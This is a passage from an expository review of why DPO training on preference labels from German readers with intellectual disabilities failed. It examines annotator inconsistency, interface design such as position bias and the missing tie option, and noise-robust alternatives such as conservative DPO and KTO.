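Here $\mu_j$ is how often the user would choose the stronger model if fully attentive, and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Choices alone are not enough to separate the two. A fully attentive person with a weak preference ($\eta_j = 1$, $\mu_j = 0.6$) and a mostly careless person with a strong one ($\eta_j = 0.2$, $\mu_j = 1$) both choose the stronger model 60% of the time.

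Cai and Li avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that $\mu$ is known and the same for everybody. That may be reasonable for users with similar questions and tastes. But suppose that $\mu$ is 0.7 for most users, while one group really does like both models equally. Its members will choose each model half the time, so the method will estimate their attentiveness as zero and the filter will discard their labels. It would also discard the labels of a group that preferred the weaker model. Cai and Li suggest clustering users when the assumption fails, but this helps only if developers suspect that such a group exists.

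Filtering by self-agreement avoids this assumption, since it doesn't require anybody to prefer a particular model. But the German experts were all more consistent than the target readers, who are the people who need the texts. A common cutoff could therefore have removed every target reader and no experts, and the resulting dataset would still have looked excellent.

Filtering within the group is less drastic, but it requires reliable scores for individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, but individual scores in the German study were still very imprecise with about twice that number. They also propose giving inconsistent people less weight, which has the same problem to a lesser degree.

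There is a reasonable case for filtering out random labels, because labels that cancel each other out have no more influence on the model than deleted labels. The danger is that developers may then believe they have learned what a group wants when they have learned only what its most consistent members, or the experts, want.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each type of answer, which is more cautious than their headline figures about filtering. Developers can follow this advice only if they know why a person's answers changed. They can't learn this from a low score on repeated pairs, because a reader with no preference and a reader confused by the task can get the same score.

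## The view that the annotation task distorts the answers

The target readers in the German study may have had clear and stable preferences that the annotation task did not record. If so, the same people could give usable labels in a better task, and developers would not need different annotators or a different learning method.

Two findings make it plausible that the annotation task distorts the answers. The target readers favoured texts on the right-hand side of the screen, so position influenced some of their labels. In earlier research, adults with intellectual disabilities gave different answers about the same topic when only the format of the question changed.

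### What each answer required

Gao and colleagues deliberately put very little on the screen. It showed only the two texts, a button under each, and three buttons along the top to go back to the previous pair, submit the answers or go to the next pair. There was no button for a tie, for "I understand neither" or for "I don't know".

Readers who pressed "I understand this text better" reported which text felt easier, not whether it was accurate or whether they liked it.

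Even on this simple screen, the reader had to read both texts, judge how well they had understood each one, compare the two judgements and press the matching button. *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*, a review of questionnaires for people with intellectual disabilities, lists making comparisons among the things that can make self-reports unreliable, along with reading and remembering a question while choosing an answer. Every answer in the German task required a comparison. Kooijmans et al. (2024) add that people in this group tend to agree with positively worded statements that they do not fully understand, so someone who fails to understand what they read can still give an answer that looks valid.

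### How the format of a question changes the answer

For *Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation* (the usual term at the time), Rubin (1995) interviewed 115 adults in the American Midwest. Rubin asked about three things that people generally like, such as home and friends, and three that they generally dislike, such as prison and pain. Each was covered in yes–no, either–or and multiple-choice questions, with or without drawings of happy and sad faces. Since most people's feelings about prison are easy to guess, Rubin could identify which formats led to wrong answers.

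The question format greatly affected how satisfied people said they were. Only 15% never contradicted themselves across three pairs of yes–no questions designed to detect people who habitually say yes or no. In the either–or and multiple-choice questions, half the sample tended to repeat the last option they had heard, although one either–or wording, "usually satisfied or usually dissatisfied", did not have this effect. People answered most often and most accurately when choosing among five faces.

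Acquiescence is the habit of saying yes whatever the question, and recency bias is the habit of choosing the last option. *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability* describes both as common among people with intellectual disabilities. According to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, biased answers are more likely when the question is more demanding. This supports the view that the task is at fault, because it means the bias is not a fixed trait of the person.

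Many people with intellectual disabilities also answer consistently when the questions suit them. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research, quotes an analysis of interviews with 11,391 adults who used disability services. Interviewers judged that 62.1% of these adults answered the questions, understood them and responded consistently. Most people answered either nearly all the questions or hardly any, and those with milder disabilities were more likely to answer. But the interviewers relied on their impressions, which is a weaker test of consistency than asking the same question twice.

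*The adaptation of self-report measures* (Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues, 2022) reviews 49 studies and collects 161 recommendations for questionnaires and interviews with people with an intellectual disability. The recommendations cover wording, answer formats, pictures and the conduct of the interview, though few are backed by much research. The review also warns against asking somebody else instead, because other people's reports of what a person in this group thinks or feels tend to be less accurate than the person's own. Developers who give up on asking target readers and ask experts instead may therefore replace one source of error with another.

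Nearly all this research concerns spoken questions about people's lives. It shows that the format can change the answers of people like the target readers, but not how much the format changed the target readers' own answers.

### The right-hand side of the screen

German readers usually read the right-hand text last, so the target readers' preference for that side resembles recency bias. The resemblance may be superficial, because both texts stayed on the screen, whereas in an interview the last option is the freshest in memory. The readers may have found the right-hand button easier to reach on a tablet. The button for the next pair was also at the top right, so choosing the right-hand text saved a little movement.

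Because the order was random, a habit of choosing one side only adds noise to the labels. It also lowers self-agreement, since a repeated pair may appear with its sides swapped, but the effect is too small to explain scores as low as the target readers'.

Developers could place one text above the other and put the "next" button in the middle. They could also show every pair in both orders. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) does this with a language model as the judge. The judge must pick a winner in each order, and the system records a tie if the two winners differ. The same procedure would work with people, but it would double the amount they have to read.

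### No way to declare a tie

Target readers had to pick one text even when the two were very similar or suited them equally well. In those cases they may have chosen whichever side was more convenient, so the lack of a tie button could have made the position bias worse.

Such cases are common when people do have a tie button. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots that were almost equally popular (an estimated preference margin of at most 0.1), the median share of ties was 21.1%. Across all the pairs analysed, the share of ties fell as the margin grew (correlation −0.575). Leaving ties out made closely matched chatbots look easier to tell apart than they were.

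Statisticians can add ties to the Bradley–Terry model with one extra number, $k$. In a common version, the probability that somebody prefers text A to text B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + k\,e^{r_B}}$$

and whatever probability remains after both texts' chances of winning is the probability of a tie. Setting $k$ to 1 gives back the ordinary model, which has no ties. If $k$ is 5, two texts with equal rewards each win one time in six and tie the other two thirds of the time. If A's reward is three points higher, A wins 80% of the time, B wins 1% and they tie 19%. An interface without a tie button turns all these ties into apparent preferences.

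*Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for video generation, also uses a model with ties and sets $k$ to 5. It reports that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable reward differences, as if people had clearly preferred one video, while the loss with ties keeps these differences near zero. A simpler remedy is to count each tie as half a preference for each output, which trains a DPO model to favour neither. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) traces this remedy to earlier work.

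Recording ties would have been especially useful in the German study, where most pairs had only one label from each group, so no second label could offset a forced guess.

If there is a tie button, some target readers might press "both the same" because it is quicker than comparing two texts. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* cites population surveys in which people with lower cognitive abilities more often answered "don't know". Researchers could check whether readers are skipping the comparison by including a few pairs in which one text is clearly harder.

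### Feeling that one understands a text

A reader can find a text easy and still misunderstand it. Säuberli and colleagues investigated this with 18 adults with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without, who read German texts of 100 to 600 words on a tablet. Each text had an original version, a professional simplification and an automatic one, and no participant read more than one version of the same text. After each text, participants rated its difficulty on a five-point scale, then saw the text again and answered four multiple-choice questions about it.

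Participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for the others. Guessing would have given about 25%. Säuberli and colleagues assumed that the professional simplifications were easier than the originals, and judged four measures by how well they distinguished the two. For readers with intellectual disabilities, the comprehension questions worked best and the difficulty ratings worst. For the other readers, the ratings worked well.

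The study also concluded that flaws in an automatically simplified text can make it harder to understand without changing how difficult it seems, especially for readers with intellectual disabilities. If that also holds for single sentences, a model trained with DPO on the German labels would learn to write texts that feel easy, even if readers misunderstood them.

Säuberli and colleagues suggest two reasons why the ratings were unreliable. Participants differed widely in reading ability and had no shared idea of what "difficult" meant. Some also lost motivation and stopped reading, after which their ratings may have been more or less random. The German task avoids the first problem because each reader compares two texts by their own standard. A comparison is therefore probably better than a separate rating, but participants can still submit answers after they have stopped reading.

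Later work has not settled how well this group can judge difficulty. Moreno and Martínez describe a Spanish experiment in which 25 people with intellectual disabilities and 25 older adults marked the words they found difficult. Those with intellectual disabilities marked fewer. They may have known more of the words or been less inclined to mark them, and only testing them on the words' meanings could distinguish these explanations. In *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, İlgen and Hattab (2025) propose measuring the clarity of health texts with both ratings and comprehension quizzes. They cite an experiment in which simplification raised correct recall from 33% to 59%, but they had not yet tested their own proposal.

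Developers could in principle make preference pairs from comprehension tests, treating the text that led to more correct answers as the chosen one. But a person who has read one simplification already knows the answer to any question about the other, so different people would have to read the two versions. The label would then describe which text the group understood better, not what any one reader preferred. Single sentences also contain little to ask questions about. Comprehension questions may therefore be more useful for testing the finished models than for labelling thousands of pairs.

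### Choosing without the original sentence

Gao's team hid the original sentence from target readers so they would not have to read a third, harder text. This shortened the task but prevented readers from noticing mistakes.

The study's screenshot of the interface contains an example. The original sentence reports that a member of parliament, formerly the treasurer of an association, is to become his party's finance officer. One simplification says that he was treasurer of the party, and the other calls him a former member of parliament. The original supports neither claim, but a reader who sees only the simplifications cannot know this and might sensibly choose the one with the more familiar words.

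Hiding the original could also make answers less stable. When two texts contradict each other, a reader with nothing to check them against may trust one today and the other next week.

The experts' results do not support this second idea, since those who saw the originals were no more consistent on average than those who did not. With only two experts in each condition, this cannot rule out a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about target readers, who might benefit more from the context or struggle more with the extra reading. Still, not seeing the original better explains why readers might prefer inaccurate texts than why they contradicted themselves.

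### Reading load and long sessions

In the final evaluation, target readers judged about 60 pairs an hour and experts about 180. At the slower rate, the average target reader's contribution of about 250 training labels would have taken more than four hours. The study spread the work over 15 sessions, each with one to ten target readers.

Comparing texts also takes memory. Säuberli and colleagues asked their participants to repeat increasingly long strings of digits. The median was 4.5 digits for those with intellectual disabilities and 7 for the others. A person who has forgotten the first text by the end of the second has to reread it or choose based on the second text alone.

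Some participants in that study did not read everything they were shown. Those with intellectual disabilities had a higher average reading speed than the others (203 words a minute against 168) because many of them skimmed or skipped texts. A few had implausible speeds of thousands of words a minute. But participants had less reason to read carefully the first time, since the text appeared again with the questions.

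Response time is hard to interpret as a measure of preference strength. *ResponseRank* treats a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference, and compares times only between similar cases because people work at different speeds. But a target reader who answers in five seconds may have a strong preference or may not have read the texts. Response times could be more useful for spotting answers given too quickly for anyone to have read both texts.

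The reading load was lighter in the German study than in Säuberli's. Each text was a simplified news sentence rather than a passage of several hundred words, and a minute per pair is enough to read both more than once. The team paid target readers by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush. Reading load could still explain some careless answers, especially late in a session. Researchers could test this by repeating some pairs early in a session and others late.

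### Two buttons or a scale

Readers could use a graded scale to say whether one text was much easier or only slightly easier than the other, and developers could then leave out the weakest preferences or give them less weight.

It is unclear how many answer options suit this group. *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability*, a randomised trial with people with intellectual disabilities, used only "yes", "somewhat" and "no", and showed participants the options on printed cards. The paper explains that more categories demand more abstraction and could lead people to leave answers blank. But Rubin's most accurate format had five faces. Säuberli and colleagues also used five levels, with words, colours and emoticons, and got poor results.

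These findings are compatible if pictures help people express a judgement without improving the judgement itself. Rubin's participants knew how they felt about their friends and needed a good way to show it. People find it harder to judge how well they understand an unfamiliar text, and a row of faces does not make that easier.

Asking about one text at a time, as in the KTO method that Gao's team suggest trying, would remove the comparison but could bring back acquiescence, because a reader who wants to be agreeable can say every text is fine instead of having to choose between two. Moreno and Martínez report another result that may illustrate this. When people judged suggested synonyms for difficult words, those with intellectual disabilities rejected every suggestion in 7.6% of cases, compared with 16.6% for older adults. Moreno and Martínez think the first group may be more flexible,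 but a habit of agreeing would produce the same difference.

### Which pairs people get to see

An annotation interface can only record preferences between texts that it shows to annotators. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that the way a preference dataset is built determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

In the German study, a model wrote 20 simplifications of a sentence, which could be paired in 190 ways, and the person building the dataset picked at most one pair. The people picking pairs also screened for texts that people with intellectual disabilities could follow. If they misjudged what these readers could follow, the mistake could not be corrected from the labels, because the readers never saw the rejected texts.

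Before supervised fine-tuning, Gao's team removed 2,322 examples in which the simplification was almost the same as the original. They did this partly because they feared that a model trained on such examples would write simplifications too similar to each other for DPO to learn much from.

The Bradley–Terry model shows how strongly the similarity between two texts could affect a reader's consistency. Suppose a reader sees many pairs with the same difference in reward, and the better text appears equally often on each side. If the reader chooses the better text with probability $p$, self-agreement is $\kappa = (2p-1)^2$.

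| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better text | Self-agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.82 |

The target readers' mean self-agreement of about 0.07 corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 0.5 between the texts, and the experts' 0.57 to a difference of roughly 2. By this calculation, target readers would have been as consistent as the experts if the difference had been about four times as large for them. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that all inconsistency comes from close choices, and making the texts more different would not stop a reader from pressing the right-hand button out of habit.

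A simple prompt was enough to produce the varied responses in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Developers could likewise prompt a simplification model to split a sentence in one version, explain a difficult word in another and leave out a detail in a third. Readers could then choose the version they found most helpful.

But if developers make the texts too different, the labels become easy to give and the model learns little from them. Almost anyone can choose between a clear sentence and an unreadable one, and a fine-tuned model may already avoid the unreadable kind. The most useful pairs probably differ in one noticeable way, while both texts remain plausible outputs. The people who built the German pairs tried to find such pairs, but they had to judge what someone else would notice.

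### Reasons to doubt that a better task would be enough

Gao's team had dealt with many of the obvious problems. A coordinator read the instructions aloud in simplified language, demonstrated the task with examples and supervised. The screen showed only two short texts and a few buttons. Yet self-agreement was still close to zero. Any remaining fault therefore probably lies in the comparison itself or in the choice of texts, and larger buttons or clearer instructions would do little to fix it.

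The experts used almost the same interface and gave much more consistent answers than the target readers. This shows that the task could produce consistent answers, but not that it suited the target readers. The experts had professional training, a detailed instruction sheet and a tutorial video, and probably found it much easier to compare two sentences.

Some inconsistency might remain in any format. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* cites studies that link lower cognitive ability to conflicting answers to similar questions and to more random response patterns. The questionnaires may have been too demanding for some respondents, so the link does not prove that the cause lies in the person. But it makes it unlikely that a new interface alone would make target readers as consistent as the experts.

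Of the design choices, forcing readers to choose between similar texts is the best-supported explanation for unstable answers. The readers had trouble with such pairs, and both the data on ties and the Bradley–Terry model suggest that close choices produce unreliable labels. Hiding the original is the explanation with the weakest evidence. No study seems to have given the same target readers the same texts under different interfaces, so the size of each effect is unknown.

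A cheaper first step would be to ask readers what they thought pressing the button meant. In *Does adapting a self-report instrument to improve its cognitive accessibility*, Kooijmans, van Langen and colleagues interviewed adults with mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning about a questionnaire before and after simplifying it, to see whether the changes helped them understand it. Similar interviews could show whether target readers took the button to mean "this one is easier", "I like this one" or "I have finished reading".

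The German team used the same interface for the final comparison between the DPO models and their reference models, so a flawed task would have affected that result too. But when readers ignore the texts, each model's share of the choices moves towards one half, so the flaw would not have made the DPO models look worse than they were. The four target readers may have disliked the DPO models more than the models' share of 0.44 suggests.

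## The view that the learning method is at fault

Labels can contain preferences that a particular training method fails to learn. Gao and colleagues suspect this happened in the German study, and suggest that offline methods without an explicit reward model, such as DPO, may be poorly suited to subtle preferences that people express inconsistently. If they are right, a different method could produce a better model from the target readers' existing labels, without new annotators or a new interface.

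One result fits this view particularly well. The target readers' labels were so erratic that a cautious method would have barely changed the models. DPO changed two of the three considerably, and the readers who judged the outputs preferred the reference models. Even if the labels contained nothing useful to learn, a better method should have done less harm.

### Why DPO can learn too much from one answer

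Suppose 55% of readers would choose text A over text B. If every reader labelled the pair, the DPO loss would be smallest at a margin of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, in favour of A. But most pairs in the German study had only one label from each group. DPO treats a single vote for A the same as unanimous support, so the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin gets. DPO therefore pushes the margin as wide for a near-tie as for a pair where everybody would choose the same text.

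Choosing a larger $\beta$ does not remove this problem, because $\beta$ only sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 3 multiplies the odds of the chosen text against the rejected one by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference model still applies when the reward model is overconfident. DPO's main safeguards are early stopping and the use of the same weights for all pairs, which means that a change that raises one pair's margin may lower another's.

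Shared weights also spread mistakes. Among 2,400 erratic labels, the chosen texts might by chance contain more names or commas than the rejected ones. A model that learns this pattern will apply it to every sentence it simplifies.

Gao and colleagues think overfitting may help explain why their models drifted from the professional simplifications, and they cite earlier work in which DPO overfitted sparse or noisy preferences. A clear sign of overfitting would be large margins on the training labels and small ones on held-out labels. The team plotted only the held-out margins, which stayed small for target readers.

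The training settings may also have contributed. The team apparently kept the learning rate of 0.0001 they chose for supervised fine-tuning, a hundred times the default in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments. The comparison is loose because the right rate depends partly on how many weights the training adjusts.

### What a reward model or fresh samples could add

An explicit reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a score. DPO's implicit reward instead adds up changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that implicit rewards depend more on superficial cues in tokens, so they often generalise worse when the wording changes. This could matter in text simplification, where a preference for splitting long sentences should apply whatever the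 sentences are about.

In the simulation by Shirali and colleagues, a reward model matched users' average reward far more often than pooled DPO did. But that test involved ranking existing texts, and the advantage seems much smaller when models have to write. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a controlled study that Gao's team cite, compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often associated with RLHF. PPO did better by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains.

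PPO also learns from fresh samples. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so once the model starts writing a new kind of sentence, there are no labels to show whether people like it. An online method keeps sampling outputs from the current model and scoring them. A reward model can do the scoring, so developers don't have to ask readers to judge every new text.

However, the reward model is still trained on the readers' original labels. If it treats a chance pattern in those labels as a preference, reinforcement learning will favour texts that exploit the error. Reward-model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024, is more cautious. It first estimates the difference in reward between two texts, then trains the language model to reproduce that difference as its margin. Near-ties then get a target close to zero, provided the reward model gives the two texts similar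 scores.

### How much any method could have learned

The agreement figures from the German study limit what any method could have achieved. Suppose that a randomly chosen member of the group picks text A with probability $p$. Two members then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A model that doesn't know who is answering can do no better than predict the more popular text. If the two options are equally popular overall, the highest possible win rate is

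$$\text{highest win rate} \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{\alpha}}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is Krippendorff's alpha.

The experts' alphas give a limit between 0.75 and 0.87. Their models reached only 0.61, so DPO may have failed to learn much of what the experts agreed on. This is probably the study's best evidence that the method is at fault, although any other method would also have had only about 2,400 labels to learn from.

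The target readers' alphas were all close to zero, so the highest win rate any pooled method could have achieved was between 0.50 and 0.57. Their models' win rates were not far below that. These limits are rough because they come from a few dozen shared pairs, and a small error in an alpha near zero changes the limit a lot. If the true alpha were 0.05, the limit would be 0.61. Even so, the target readers' pooled labels probably left much less room for improvement than the experts' did.

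### Allowing for wrong answers

Developers can make DPO allow for mistakes by assuming a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a recorded answer is the opposite of the person's stable preference. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the recorded choice. One version, conservative DPO, gives some weight to the possibility that the person really preferred the other text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

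The loss is smallest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. If the flip rate is 0.37, that probability is 0.63, which corresponds to a margin of 0.53, and training does not push the margin any higher.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

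Averaged over random labelling mistakes, this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. It is therefore meant to recover what DPO would have learned if annotators had made no such mistakes.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin towards the recorded choice when the flip rate is 0.37. The target readers' mean self-agreement of 0.07 implies this rate if every pair has the same flip rate. The experts' mean self-agreement implies a rate of about 0.12.

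| Loss | Push at margin 0 | Push at margin 0.5 | Push at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| Robust DPO | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.47 |

A negative value means that training reduces the margin, which conservative DPO does once the model becomes too confident. Robust DPO keeps increasing the margin, and does so more strongly than ordinary DPO, because it amplifies every label and relies on the errors cancelling out. That may work with plenty of data, but with one label per pair it could make overfitting worse. For the German labels, conservative DPO seems safer.

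Both losses assume that annotators have a stable preference on every pair and make mistakes independently at a known rate. Some target readers found both texts equally suitable, so there was no correct answer to flip. A single rate is also doubtful because some readers agreed with themselves more often than others, although the individual scores are imprecise. For a reader who guesses every time, the flip rate is 0.5 and the robust loss involves division by zero.

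Noise correction can also remove a minority's preferences. Suppose that 70% of readers sincerely prefer text A and 30% prefer text B. If developers mistake the minority's answers for errors and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3, robust DPO will train the model as if everybody prefers A. Correction helps when people share a preference but record it unreliably, and does harm when they accurately record different preferences.

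### KTO: learning from one text at a time

Gao and colleagues propose trying Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly than gains.

KTO works as follows:

1. A person reads one output and marks it as acceptable or unacceptable.
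2. The training program calculates the output's log-ratio, $r = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, as in DPO.
3. It compares $r$ with a reference point $z$, an estimate of how far the model has moved from its reference model overall.
4. It adjusts the weights to raise $r$ above $z$ for acceptable outputs and lower it below $z$ for unacceptable ones.

The loss for a single output is

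$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_A\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z))\big] & \text{if acceptable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-r))\big] & \text{if unacceptable} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of the two kinds of label. If both are 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 1, an acceptable text with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.48, and an unacceptable one with a log-ratio of −3 has a loss of 0.40.

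KTO gives less weight than DPO to labels that strongly contradict the model. DPO's gradient weight rises from 0.50 at a margin of zero to 0.95 when the model ranks a pair against the label by a margin of 3. KTO's falls from 0.25 to 0.05 when its scaled log-ratio, $\beta(r-z)$, goes from zero to 3 points on the wrong side. A label that looks like a mistake therefore has little effect under KTO, but the model also learns slowly when the label is right and the model is badly wrong.

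When KTO's two weights are equal, randomly flipping labels at a constant rate shrinks the differences in average KTO loss between models but does not change which model has the lowest loss. KTO can therefore tolerate this kind of noise without an estimate of the flip rate, though noisy labels still carry less information. KTO is less useful for a group with conflicting tastes. If 55% of people find a text acceptable, KTO keeps moving towards the majority's answer, while DPO with enough labels would settle on a modest margin.

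KTO relies on each annotator having a standard for what is acceptable, and pooled training relies on those standards being comparable. Judging one text is easier than comparing two, but annotators who approve of nearly everything provide little information. Gao and colleagues also hope that KTO would account for loss aversion. But developers set the weights $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_U$, and the annotators' labels do not show how much more a bad text bothers them than a good one pleases them.

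Gao and colleagues suggest a low-effort trial that splits each pair in the existing dataset, labelling the chosen text acceptable and the rejected one unacceptable. Splitting the pairs adds no information about what readers want, and it may introduce false labels. The people who built the pairs tried to include only suitable texts, so if a reader preferred one of two good simplifications, the other would be wrongly labelled unacceptable.

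The team left running KTO on these labels for future research, and nobody seems to have published the results of doing so. However, *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) cites a version of the German study dated 2026, with a slightly shorter title, and that version may contain new experiments.

### Evidence that DPO can pass on group differences

If DPO generally could not learn how groups' judgements differ, models trained on different groups would behave alike. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested this with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They rated each response on a five-point scale for five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and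 stereotypical bias. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, with about three raters per pair.

The responses came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without safety filtering, and were often offensive. According to the extended version of the paper, the team sometimes varied them by telling the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality. The team also removed about a quarter of recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform answers, so the remaining participants were fairly attentive.

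In a statistical model that accounted for other characteristics, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated responses about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then turned ratings into training pairs and used DPO to train separate models on each group's feedback. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated the comparisons on seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results.

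Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences (p-values of 0.002, 0.010 and 0.001), but the differences are small. DPO on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, roughly seven times the gender difference.

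These labels were also much more consistent across people than the German target readers' labels. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups, similar to the German experts' figures. The study therefore shows that DPO can pass on a group difference when members of each group agree moderately well, but it doesn't show that DPO could do so when agreement is close to zero.

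### Better scores without a test of satisfaction

GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, scored the trained models' outputs. Its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time, but no participant group judged the models trained on its own ratings. The results therefore show that the models changed, but not whether the people who supplied the ratings would prefer the changed models.

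This gap matters because, in each comparison, the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the model with the better score. Black participants, for instance, had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had, but the model trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness than the one trained on White participants' ratings. Perhaps training on the more favourable ratings changed the model less. Or the model may have learned a kind of emotional awareness that Black participants value but GPT-4o-mini's scores do not capture. Only a test with the participants could distinguish these possibilities.

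Ali and colleagues also compared ways of preparing the same toxicity ratings for DPO. The table gives the change in toxicity relative to a model without fine-tuning.

| What varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Handling disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| | Use only the first rater's answer | −0.146 |
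| | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two options | −0.198 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but keeping every rating also provides more training data. Averaging the ratings is a fairer comparison because, like the majority vote, it leaves one rating per response, and it still reduced toxicity 45% more than the majority vote did. An average preserves some information about how strongly people objected, which a majority vote discards. Requiring unanimity did worst, probably in large part because raters differed on about 85% of responses, leaving few examples to learn from.

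The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the two-option version. All participants had used five points, and the researchers merged the categories afterwards. The two-option version left out neutral answers, so it contained fewer ratings. The result suggests that developers should keep the gradations they have already collected. It is little evidence of which scale people find easiest to use, or of whether graded answers from the German target readers would have been reliable.

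### Two methods called GRPO

The study also compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that learns from fresh samples. For each prompt, GRPO generates several outputs (the "group" in its name) and gives each a numerical reward. It then makes the outputs whose rewards are above the group's average more probable.

Group Robust Preference Optimization, in which the groups are groups of people, is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, though both are abbreviated GRPO. Group Relative Policy Optimization does not balance the interests of different people unless developers build this into the reward.

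Ali and colleagues trained models with DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization to reduce toxicity and increase emotional awareness at the same time. On datasets of the same size, DPO lowered toxicity about eight times as much as the other method (0.159 compared with 0.020) and raised emotional awareness about three times as much (0.084 compared with 0.029).

This is evidence against the idea that fresh samples and numerical rewards will automatically make up for a small preference dataset. But it comes from one implementation of one online method, whose success depends heavily on the reward and the training settings. PPO's small advantage in the earlier comparison is evidence in favour of online methods. Neither study used labels as inconsistent as those of the German target readers.

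### Smaller tests with teachers and countries

DPO has also worked for a small professional group outside text simplification. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) used it to train a model that writes feedback for students on a university probability course. Teaching assistants saw two suggestions for each student's answer and could choose one, edit it or write their own. Their final version became the chosen text, and any suggestion they edited or did not use became a rejected text. The researchers retrained the model after each assignment, so later rounds included suggestions from the updated model.

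In a blind test, ten current or former members of the course staff preferred the DPO model's feedback in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found neither suitable in the rest. They also rated the DPO model's feedback more insightful than that of a model with supervised fine-tuning alone (3.13 versus 2.82 out of 5).

This success came from an average of only 1,408 preference examples per round, fewer than each group supplied in the German study. The starting model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Gao's team also used, so a small dataset and an eight-billion-parameter model are not enough to explain why DPO failed. But the assistants were professionals who could write a better answer when they disliked both suggestions, an option the German readers lacked.

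Results during the course were less consistent. Assistants chose DPO feedback 16.3% of the time and GPT-4o's 14.8% in the third round, compared with 27.5% and 13.8% in the fifth. In most of the remaining cases, they wrote their own. Each assistant graded different problems and the assignments changed, so these figures reflect differences in the work as well as improvements in the model. The study covered one course and did not measure what students thought of the feedback. It shows that DPO can please teachers, but students' preferences may differ.

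A small, informal experiment on country differences found much weaker effects. Researchers trained separate DPO models on the choices of PRISM participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, with about 600 pairs per country. They used only conversations that had not been steered towards values or controversy. The models differed slightly in style, but none reliably matched public opinion in its own country better than opinion elsewhere.

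The experiment mainly shows that training on one country's choices does not automatically produce a model with that country's views. It does not show that DPO failed to learn what the participants wanted. The training conversations covered different subjects from the opinion surveys, so the labels may have contained nothing about those opinions. The model also had only half a billion parameters, and no participants judged its outputs.

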